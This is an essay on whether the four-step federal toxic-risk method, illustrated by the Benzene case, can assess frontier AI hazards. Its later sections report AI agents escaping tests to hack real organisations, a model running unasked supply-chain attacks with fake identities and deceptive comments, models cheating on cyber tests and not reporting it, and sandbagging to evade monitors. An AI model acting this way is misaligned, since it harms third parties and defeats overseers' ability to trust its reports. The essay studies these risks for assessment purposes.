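# Can frontier AI hazards be assessed by the four-step method of US federal risk assessment?

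## The Benzene decision and the four steps

Benzene is a colorless liquid that evaporates readily and goes into motor fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. People who breathe a lot of it over many years have a higher risk of leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Between 1977 and 1987, US regulators, companies, unions and judges fought over how much benzene employers could allow in workplace air. During the same period, scientists and regulators developed the four-step method that federal agencies have since commonly used to assess toxic hazards: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. They designed it for chemicals. Anyone who wants to apply it to the most capable AI models should first know what it requires for a chemical, and benzene is the case in which the law spelled out those requirements.

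### The limit of 1978

In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, adopted a benzene limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in air. Justice Stevens (1980) recounted in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reviewed the limit in 1974 and did not recommend changing it. Studies suggested that benzene might cause leukemia, but every known case had followed very high exposure. Two years later NIOSH called the proof of a causal link "conclusive" and asked for a limit as low as possible, though it conceded that it still lacked data on how the risk changed with the amount breathed.

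In February 1978, OSHA cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Its general policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. OSHA therefore did not have to show that 10 ppm was dangerous, and it did not invite comments on the point. The evidence of harm at that level was thin. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and there were no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures. Compliance would require about $266 million in capital investment and roughly another $200 million in first-year running costs, and would lower the exposure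 of some 35,000 employees.

Industry challenged the rule in court. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck it down, and the Supreme Court affirmed on July 2, 1980, in the case lawyers call *Benzene*.

### What the Court asked for

Stevens based the lead opinion on a definition that OSHA had never cited in its long explanation of the rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. Stevens reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only when it threatens workers with a *significant* risk of harm, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking either unsafe. Before OSHA may issue a permanent standard, it must therefore find that such a risk exists under present conditions and that a change in practice would remove or lessen it. OSHA had not found a significant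 risk from benzene at 10 ppm.

Five Justices voted against the rule and four for it, but the five did not agree on their reasons. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined all of the Stevens opinion, and Justice Powell joined most of it. Justice Rehnquist joined none of it. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the Secretary of Labor a choice between lives and costs that Congress had to make itself. Justice Marshall dissented, joined by Justices Brennan, White and Blackmun. The requirement of a significant risk therefore had four votes, one short of a majority. Part III-D, which explains how an agency could meet the requirement and contains most of what an analyst would want from the case, had only three votes because Powell did not join it.

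OSHA had argued that industry should have to prove a safe level, but Stevens put the burden of proof on the agency. OSHA had to show with substantial evidence that it was "at least more likely than not" that workers who breathe 10 ppm for years run a significant risk. Substantial evidence is evidence in the agency's record that a reasonable person could accept as adequate for the finding. The "more likely than not" probability is separate from the risk to each worker, which may be small, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The agency has to be more than half sure that the risk is at least that large, but it does not have to show that any worker will probably fall ill.

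Stevens used two examples to illustrate how large a risk must be to count as significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will give a person fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene will kill, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act on it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. He wrote that the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency had no duty to calculate an exact probability. Burger joined all of this but was still uneasy about the demand that OSHA quantify a risk sufficiently to call it significant, and wrote, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say."

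Part III-D also gives OSHA leeway when data are poor. OSHA does not need scientific certainty. It may interpret data on carcinogens using conservative assumptions, which risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports those assumptions. Stevens added that an agency that sets a limit on imperfect evidence can require monitoring and medical tests below that limit, and can tighten the limit later if the results call for it.

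In a separate opinion, Powell wrote that the statute does not require an agency to quantify risk in every case. In his view, OSHA must use the best known estimation techniques where they exist. If none gives a reasonable number, OSHA may find a significant hazard based on the weight of expert testimony and opinion, but it must have substantial evidence that no reasonable estimate is possible. Powell thought the question was close on the benzene record but sided against OSHA. He also concluded that a standard's costs must bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits, a question Stevens did not reach.

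Powell's approach is the attractive one for a hazard that is hard to quantify, and it had more support than a lone concurrence suggests. The four dissenters would have upheld a rule whose own drafters called precise quantification impossible. With Powell, that makes five of the nine Justices who did not insist on a number in every case. However, no single opinion received all five votes. The discussion of judicial review covers how later courts have treated the point.

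### Two deaths in 30,000 workers

OSHA did have a number in front of it. An industry witness had fitted a dose-response curve to the studies of exposed workers and testified that, even on the most conservative extrapolation, current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years in a population of about 30,000. The unit is awkward, so it helps to convert it:

2 deaths ÷ (30,000 workers × 6 years) ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers per year

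1.1 per 100,000 × 45 years ≈ 50 per 100,000, or about 1 in 2,000

OSHA assumes a working life of 45 years in its cancer estimates. Over that period, the industry's own upper estimate comes to a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might well find significant and 500,000 times the risk that he dismissed. OSHA could have accepted the industry's estimate and argued that the risk was still too high.

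OSHA rejected the witness's figure instead. It cited a study with seven excess leukemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years, a rate about forty times the witness's, though at higher exposures than those then current. Then it relied on its policy: since benzene had no safe level and nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, OSHA had to choose the most protective feasible limit. Stevens thought OSHA might have believed that the true number of deaths was higher, that two deaths in six years were significant, or that the number was irrelevant. Only the last reading had support in what the agency had written, and on his reading of the statute it was insufficient. The Court therefore never held that 1 in 2,000 is insignificant, and Stevens expressly declined to say what findings the record could support.

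The conversion describes an average worker under the exposures of the time, most of which were well below the legal limit. The petrochemical industry, for instance, reported that only 60 of 496 exposed employees worked at levels between 1 and 10 ppm. OSHA had to make a finding about 10 ppm, and someone who breathed that level for a whole career would have run a higher risk than the average worker.

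### The same limit, nine years later

In September 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in *Benzene* (1987), which also added a short-term limit of 5 ppm and took effect that December. During the rulemaking OSHA had asked commenters the Court's question, whether a 1 ppm limit would substantially reduce a significant risk. NIOSH replied that lowering the limit from 10 ppm would reduce the risk of leukemia, but that an eight-hour average without a limit on short exposures would not give the protection OSHA wanted.

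This time the agency had estimates. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygienists' magazine *The Synergist*, reports that the agency predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit of 1 ppm, and that feasibility kept it from setting a lower one. A later rule supports this figure. When OSHA (2006) regulated hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, it estimated the remaining risk at 10 to 45 deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years and noted that this range overlaps its estimate for benzene at the current limit.

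Ten in 1,000 is the risk that remains after the tenfold cut in the limit, and it is ten times Stevens's example of a risk that might well be significant. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, which is an assumption, the same analysis implies a risk of about 100 in 1,000 at the old limit. With risks this high, OSHA hardly needed to argue over where significance begins. The estimate is also about twenty times the 1 in 2,000 worked out above. Part of that gap arises because the higher estimate is for a worker who breathes benzene at the limit for a whole career, while the lower one is for an average worker who mostly breathed less, so the gap does not measure how far off the industry witness was.

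The 1987 rule survived, and its limit of 1 ppm is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The 1978 rule had set the same limit, but by 1987 OSHA had gathered more data and stated how large the risk was. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that in the years between the two rules, about 9,600 American workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene, and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm.

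### The Red Book

The Congress of 1979–1980 had meanwhile ordered a study of how federal agencies assess risks to public health (Public Law 96-528). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for the study, and a committee of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, carried it out between October 1981 and January 1983. The committee's report was *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book.

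Frank Press, the Council's chairman, explained the reasons for the study in his letter of transmittal. He wrote that agencies often found it hard to present the scientific basis of their decisions convincingly, and that critics had recently questioned several of them. He listed saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation, asbestos, air pollutants and "a host of other substances." He did not name benzene. Because the list begins with food and the FDA paid for the study, the disputes over food additives seem a more direct cause than the Supreme Court's decision. The committee did hear from people who knew the benzene dispute at first hand. Among those it thanked were a deputy director of OSHA's health standards programs and health and safety officials from the AFL-CIO's Industrial Union Department and the American Petroleum Institute, the two organizations named in the case's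 title. *Benzene* was therefore part of the Red Book's background, but this evidence does not justify calling it the origin.

The committee did not recommend a radical reorganization. Press summarized its finding that the basic problem in risk assessment is incomplete data, and that moving the work from one office to another does not fill the gaps.

### The four steps, with benzene as the example

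A *hazard* is the capacity of a substance, system or event to cause harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. A *risk* is the probability and severity of harm under stated conditions of exposure. Benzene in a sealed drum is as hazardous as benzene in the air of a tire plant, but it poses less risk.

**Hazard identification** establishes whether an agent can cause a given harm. The Environmental Protection Agency's summary of the framework, *The NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*, lists what goes into the judgment: the route of exposure in the experiments, the type and severity of the effects, whether the findings are biologically plausible, and whether they agree across studies. At the time of the 1978 benzene rule, scientists had not managed to induce leukemia in laboratory animals, so the evidence came from workers who had breathed high concentrations and fallen ill. By 1976 NIOSH regarded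 the question as settled. The Justices who struck the rule down on statutory grounds faulted OSHA for going almost straight from this step to a limit. A NIOSH witness expressed this attitude at the hearing, saying that if benzene causes leukemia, "exposure really is almost moot."

**Dose-response assessment** estimates how the frequency or severity of harm changes with the amount of the agent received. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, followed a group of workers exposed to benzene on the job. Their leukemia mortality was 3.37 times the expected rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.41. That result alone belongs to hazard identification. For the dose-response assessment, the researchers grouped the workers by cumulative exposure, which combines the concentration in the air with the years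 spent breathing it, and compared the groups. Such data usually come from exposures far above those that concern a regulator, so the assessor has to extrapolate downward. How to do that has long been disputed, and the dispute comes up again below in the discussion of what could count as a dose for AI.

**Exposure assessment** estimates who comes into contact with the agent, by what route, how much, how often and for how long. More than a million American workers had some low-level occupational exposure to benzene in the 1970s. About 795,000 of them worked at gas stations, which the 1978 rule did not cover. Past exposure is harder to establish than present exposure. In 1977 NIOSH reported a leukemia rate at least five times the expected one at two Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubber-based film, but it underestimated the historical exposures, giving them as roughly zero to 15 ppm. The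 report appeared to supply the missing evidence of harm near the legal limit, and OSHA issued an emergency standard partly because of it. However, a 1948 Ohio health department report had put levels at one of the plants well over 100 ppm, with peaks in some areas up to 1,000. The error did not cast doubt on the leukemia deaths, but OSHA had to concede that it could not link them to any particular level of exposure, which made the dose-response estimate based on those exposures unusable.

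**Risk characterization** combines the dose-response relationship with the exposures to estimate the risk, and states how uncertain that estimate is. The industry witness's estimate of two deaths in six years and OSHA's estimate of 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm are both risk characterizations. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates the deaths caused by the delay by combining counts of 238,000 exposed workers in seven occupational categories with dose-response data from three epidemiological studies.

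A risk estimate can be useful even when it is very uncertain. Stevens gave the example of OSHA's rule on coke ovens, where workers breathe fumes from baked coal. OSHA calculated more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 workers and thought that its rule might prevent them all. The Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body, expected the rule to save between 8 and 35 lives a year among 14,000 workers. As yearly rates, the two estimates differ by a factor of between about 4 and 17, and OSHA never chose between them. Yet even the lowest figure implies more than 25 deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. When the whole range is above or below any plausible threshold, an agency can make its finding without choosing a single number. The finding is harder to make when the threshold falls within the range, or when nobody can say how wide the range is.

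### Measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it

The Council's committee concluded that risk assessment and risk management are "two distinct elements," in the phrase that EPA quotes, and that agencies should keep them conceptually separate. Risk assessment is estimating how large a risk is, and risk management is deciding whether to accept it and, if not, what to do and who should pay. Assessment produced the estimate that exposure to 1 ppm of benzene over a working life kills about 10 workers in 1,000. OSHA made a management decision when it set the limit no lower than 1 ppm because industry could not feasibly do better. A person could accept the estimate and still dispute the decision.

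*Benzene* contained nearly the same distinction three years earlier. Marshall wrote in his dissent that facts can at most define a risk statistically, and that whether the risk is tolerable is partly a matter of policy. Stevens agreed in a footnote, writing that an agency needs substantial evidence for its finding on the level of risk, but that its judgment that this level is significant will rest largely on policy. OSHA's 1978 cancer policy had merged the two by using a rule about what to do in the absence of proof in place of an estimate of how much harm there was.

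In practice the separation is less clean than the Council's phrase suggests. An assessor who assumes, to be cautious, that risk falls in a straight line down to zero dose brings a preference about safety into the measurement. Stevens permitted such choices. Agencies often fix them in advance as default assumptions, and an assessment of AI would need a great many of them.

### From benzene to AI

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes whenever someone releases a better one, whereas benzene is always the same molecule. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do. For example, testers might have a model carry out a simulated attack on a computer network and record how far it gets.

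*Uplift* is the increase in a person's or group's success at a task when they have the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If 20 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Excess deaths in the Dow study were also measured against a baseline, by comparing the three leukemias with the 0.2 that researchers would have expected anyway. But a leukemia death is itself the harm, while a novice's success at a laboratory task is at most one condition of a harm that would still require someone with the intent, materials and opportunity to cause it.

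Can an analyst apply the four steps to a frontier model and produce a risk estimate that the evidence supports? Could a federal agency base a finding of significant risk on that estimate that a court would uphold?

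## Hazard identification: showing that a model can cause the harm

The National Research Council's committee called hazard identification a yes-or-no question in theory, but added that few chemicals have human data good enough to answer it. Assessors therefore often ask an easier question, such as whether the chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals. Testers of frontier models have to make a similar substitution, because no one can ethically test whether a model helps a stranger make a nerve agent. They measure something related and argue from the result that the model can cause the harm.

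The assessor must first name a specific harm, as OSHA had to when it linked benzene to leukemia. The claim that a model is dangerous is too vague to assess, as it would be for a solvent. Three harms matter most here: a person with basic training making a known chemical or biological weapon, an expert team making a new one, and AI agents breaking into computer networks, whether or not anyone told them to. An *AI agent* is a model that can use tools such as a web browser and works through many steps without a person directing each one.

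### Four kinds of evidence and their AI counterparts

The committee listed four kinds of evidence for this step and gave them very different weights. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Evidence in 1983 | Weight the committee gave it | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology: studies of exposed people | The most convincing, but hard to gather | Records of incidents |
| Animal tests | Generally reliable, and the most commonly available | Realistic trials and simulations |
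| Short-term laboratory tests, such as whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria | Supporting evidence, rarely if ever enough alone | Quick benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions |
| Comparison of molecular structure with known carcinogens | A reason to test further | Inference from similar models or from training compute |

Incident records can be better than epidemiology for showing that a harm is possible. A case of leukemia doesn't reveal whether benzene caused it, so researchers need hundreds of workers and an expected rate before they can blame benzene. A computer intrusion can leave logs that record which agent ran which command. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its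 internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. One well-documented intrusion like these is enough to show that frontier models can break into a real organization.

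Incident records are much worse than epidemiology at giving rates. Outsiders usually learn of an incident because the developer or the victim discloses it, and nobody publishes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Public registers do not supply the missing data. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and concerns a product launch that had not yet led to any reported harm, so an epidemiologist would not count it as a case. The committee also objected that nobody wants to release a new chemical and find out years later that it was a powerful carcinogen, and the same objection applies to weapons.

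To identify AI hazards, assessors can use trials and simulations in place of animal tests. The National Research Council's committee trusted animal tests because they had generally proved reliable, and it thought the best evidence was a consistent positive result in both sexes and in several strains and species. AI simulations have no such track record. However, a simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so an intrusion test resembles a real intrusion more closely than a rat resembles a human. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI models have taken over a hardened network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, though the network had no human defenders. Weapons tests are less realistic, because researchers can ask novices to attempt harmless laboratory procedures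 with a model's help but cannot let anyone finish a weapon. For intrusion, a good simulation therefore deserves almost as much weight as an animal test, but for weapons it deserves less.

Quick benchmarks deserve less weight than the short-term tests of 1983. AISI's private question sets on chemistry and biology cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. In 2024 a model outscored biology PhD holders on the biology set for the first time, and AISI reported in 2025 that frontier models had since far surpassed the PhD holders. The committee valued bacterial tests because experiments supported a link between mutation and cancer. The link between a high benchmark score and a finished weapon is far less certain, since a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. A benchmark is useful for deciding which models need a slower and more expensive test.

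Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into building a model, resembles molecular structure in that an assessor can know it before running any test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds that models with more training compute score higher at any given amount of computing during use, so training compute is still informative. But it also finds that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using roughly 25 times as much compute (10 to the power of 1.4) when the model runs. A regulator who screens by training compute alone could therefore miss a smaller model that someone runs for longer.

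Developers also reason from one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This reverses the logic of 1983, when resemblance to a known carcinogen could only raise suspicion. If the developer has tested both models, the comparison is stronger than one based on structure alone, but it can hide changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places the model behind the company's larger ones in capability, yet tests found a higher, though still very low, risk of misaligned behavior than in earlier Sonnet models.

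### What a model can do: chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

In June 2026 Anthropic applied both levels to a model it released in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not as crossing the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called the CB-2 conclusion a "much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

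An assessor should base a hazard finding on the evidence behind the CB-1 label rather than copy either judgment. The assessor needs to know who attempted which tasks, with what help, and how people did without the model. A company can sensibly *treat* a model as capable, as a precaution, before it has proved the capability. But in *Benzene*, Stevens did not accept a precautionary policy in place of a finding.

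The CB-2 judgment is negative, so it depends on whether the tests could have detected the capability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later version, notes that the newest known automated CB-2 test was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. A test from an earlier model generation may no longer distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one well past it. The critique recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent assessments. The Council's committee left the same problem open for chemicals. It asked whether negative results should count for less and whether assessors should weight a study by its statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

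### What a model does unasked

For benzene, the first step is complete once a toxicologist has shown that it causes leukemia. A model, unlike benzene, has behavior, so the assessor must also ask about its *propensity*, meaning how often, under stated conditions, it does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes the same division for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using the model and unauthorized action by the model itself.

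Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond an assigned security test and carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block attacks. Help Net Security reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews.

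Some of these runs are hard to classify. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain all of the behavior.

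OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI based this partly on a simulation that used its own internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from a software security company, gives the counts of serious flags. If Sol ran the same number of tasks as Astra, the rates are:

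Astra: 34 ÷ 54,218 ≈ 6 per 10,000 tasks

Sol: 73 ÷ 54,218 ≈ 13 per 10,000 tasks

Astra did about twice as well as Sol on OpenAI's test but more than four times as badly on AISI's. Both results can be correct, because a model's propensity depends on the setting. OpenAI replayed ordinary coding work, while AISI placed the model in a security test where an attack was one way to proceed. AISI's approach is similar to that of toxicologists who give animals the highest dose they can tolerate to make a test as sensitive as possible. Such a test can show that a chemical causes cancer, but not how many people will get cancer at ordinary doses. Likewise, the 29.2 percent is strong evidence that Astra can attack unasked but poor evidence of how often it will. OpenAI's lower figure does not refute this evidence. The company cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability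 across settings, and Socket notes that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Events outside simulations support the finding. During a routine evaluation, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with live internet access. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), both developers had by then reported break-ins at real organizations during their own safety tests. The committee wanted similar results in several strains and species, and similar behavior in models from two companies is a rough equivalent.

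OpenAI pointed out that the task prompt specified which networks were in scope but not how the agents were allowed to use the open internet, and AISI accepted that this may have contributed to the attacks. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. These test conditions matter for deciding who was at fault and for estimating how often such attacks would happen in normal use. They matter less for hazard identification, because it only requires showing that the behavior can occur and because people outside laboratories also give incomplete instructions.

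### How the tests can mislead

A test can fail to draw out everything a model can do, which evaluators call *under-elicitation*. To keep tests affordable, evaluators cap the number of steps, the time or the money an agent may use. AISI explained that these caps used to make little difference because many models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the caps now changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. In an assessment, under-elicitation appears as a plain statement that the model did not complete the task. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know how much computing the testers allowed, which tools the agent had, and whether its score was still rising when they stopped. Even a successful result may understate what the model can do. AISI presented its result on the hardened network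 as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Scores can also be too high. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by solving a security problem, and all five models in one comparison sometimes tried to get around the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A successful shortcut appears in the results as a solved problem. AISI found that models did not consistently report cheating when asked, so someone has to examine the transcripts. Transcripts are also useful because, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, two models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or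 misreport their progress.

A model can change its behavior because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers measure tumor rates in rats. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and AISI named it as the main limitation of its Astra result. The error could go in either direction, since a model might hold back because it expects testers to be watching, or attack more freely because the targets are not real. Hiding the clues is difficult. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and took initial steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

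Evaluation awareness can also distort capability tests if it leads a model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. This shows that Astra can hide its capabilities, but not whether it would do so unprompted. In an assessment, evaluation awareness would show up as a low rate of bad behavior or a low capability score. The assessor should ask whether the testers measured awareness and whether results changed when they made the setting more realistic.

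The last problem is that the system being tested changes. The committee told assessors to consider whether a carcinogenic contaminant in the test substance could have caused the tumors. The equivalent question for AI is which model, with which tools and safeguards, produced the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, and the configuration for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests and added appendices on two more models and a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI also warns that the card's figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. A usable assessment records the exact version, date, tools, safeguards and computing budget, not just a product name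 and a score. It also states which later changes would require a new test.

### Which hazards pass the first step

An analyst can already complete hazard identification for computer intrusion. The evidence includes break-ins at real organizations, similar behavior in models from two developers, and simulations that reproduce it. Comparable evidence for a chemical would be human cases as well as positive animal tests. The finding covers attacks directed by a person and attacks a model starts without being asked, but the analyst should record the two separately because different safeguards address them.

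The evidence is weaker for known chemical and biological weapons. Models outperform experts on written questions, and Anthropic takes precautions as if its strongest models could help people who have basic training make such weapons. This evidence resembles positive short-term tests of a chemical, so it justifies serious concern and further work. It does not include a demonstration that models help people do the practical work. For new weapons, Anthropic judges that its models do not pose this hazard, but it is unsure, so an assessor should record the hazard as unresolved.

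Chemistry's approach to hazard identification suits positive findings about AI models better than negative ones. If an agent has broken into a real network, a larger budget or a better test will not overturn that result. A finding that a model *cannot* do something holds only for the version, tools and effort tested, and it needs rechecking whenever any of them changes.

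## Dose-response assessment: what could count as the dose

For benzene, the dose is the concentration in the air combined with the years a worker spends breathing it. For a frontier model, nobody has settled what the dose would be. It could be how capable the model is, how much help a person gets from it, how much computing an attack uses, or how many hours someone spends talking to it. An analyst has to choose one before estimating how harm changes with it, and the options that suit the worst harms are poor measures of dose.

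### What a dose has to do

A usable dose must meet three requirements. An assessor must be able to measure it in the same unit in the test and in the world. Harm must change with the dose in some regular way, usually rising as the dose rises. The dose must also keep its meaning long enough for an agency to collect the data, write a rule and enforce it.

Benzene meets all of them. An inspector in a tire plant and a researcher with an exposure chamber both measure it in parts per million. Leukemia mortality rises with cumulative exposure. Ohio officials measured the same molecule in 1948 that OSHA regulated in 1987, so an accurate old measurement was still useful forty years later.

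Choosing a unit of dose can be difficult even in toxicology. To convert a dose from rats to humans, assessors can match the two by body weight, by body surface area, or by concentration in food, water or air. The National Research Council's committee found no established scientific basis for choosing among these methods, and the choice can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. Toxicologists also usually know how much of a chemical they gave the animal but not how much reached the organ where the tumor grew. AI has a similar gap between the text a model gives someone and how much that text helps them.

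### Several curves through the same points

In the high-dose animal tests of 1983, one group of animals received the highest tolerable dose, a second received half as much, and a third received none, so toxicologists had only one or two points from which to draw a dose-response curve. To estimate the risk at the much lower doses people usually encounter, an assessor fits a curve to the points and extends it downward.

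Unfortunately, several curves fit equally well. The committee plotted five of them through data from one experiment on mice. They agree at the tested doses and spread apart below them. In one, the risk disappears below a threshold. In another, called supralinear, small doses are more dangerous than their size suggests. The committee also cited an earlier comparison of three models for dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen. The models estimated the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. The highest of these is 90 times the lowest, although all three came from the same chemical and the same species. (The committee's text says that the models with the lowest doses imply the lower risk per unit of dose, but its numbers imply the opposite.)

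Using more animals does not solve the problem. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumors by 1 percent, but regulators often want to know about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. For a risk of one in a million, a laboratory would need about 3 million animals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one extra tumor, even if no animal developed tumors from other causes.

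The committee could not tell from the data which curve was right, so it turned to biology. Most experts rejected the supralinear curve because they could hardly imagine a mechanism that would produce it. They found a threshold plausible but could not confirm one. In the 24,000-animal study, bladder cancer seemed to have a threshold until analysts replotted the data at a finer scale and saw tumors increasing even at the lowest doses. Regulators still disagree about whether to assume a straight line down to zero, as discussed later under default assumptions.

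An AI assessor would have the same trouble with competing curves and would have less theory to help choose among them. But the assessor first needs something to put on the horizontal axis. Here is how the four candidates compare:

| Candidate dose | Same unit in test and world? | Does harm rise with it? | Does it stay stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Rarely | Probably, at an unknown rate | No, because models outgrow the tests |
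| Assistance to a person | Partly: prompts are countable, useful help is not | Unproven for laboratory work | No, because the models change |
| Computing effort per attempt | Yes, in tokens or dollars | Success at hacking does; harm is unmeasured | Only for one version of a model |
| Hours of personal use | Yes | Plausibly, for harms to the user | Partly |

### Capability scores

A dose is the amount of an agent that someone receives. A model's score on a capability benchmark describes the agent itself, so it is closer to what toxicologists call *potency*, which is higher for chemicals that cause cancer at lower doses. An analyst could still rank successive models by score and treat them as increasing doses of one substance. People do roughly this when they ask how much more dangerous the next model will be.

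The most promising score for this purpose is the *time horizon*, which measures what a model can do by how long the same work takes a human expert. An hour of expert work means something outside the test, unlike the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the institute's test suite.

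By May 2026 models were becoming too capable for this measure. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without a limit on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon, so it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. (A *token* is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) A measure that stops working within a year or two is a poor basis for a rule. No one has data showing how much harm comes with each extra hour of horizon, either.

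### The assistance a person receives

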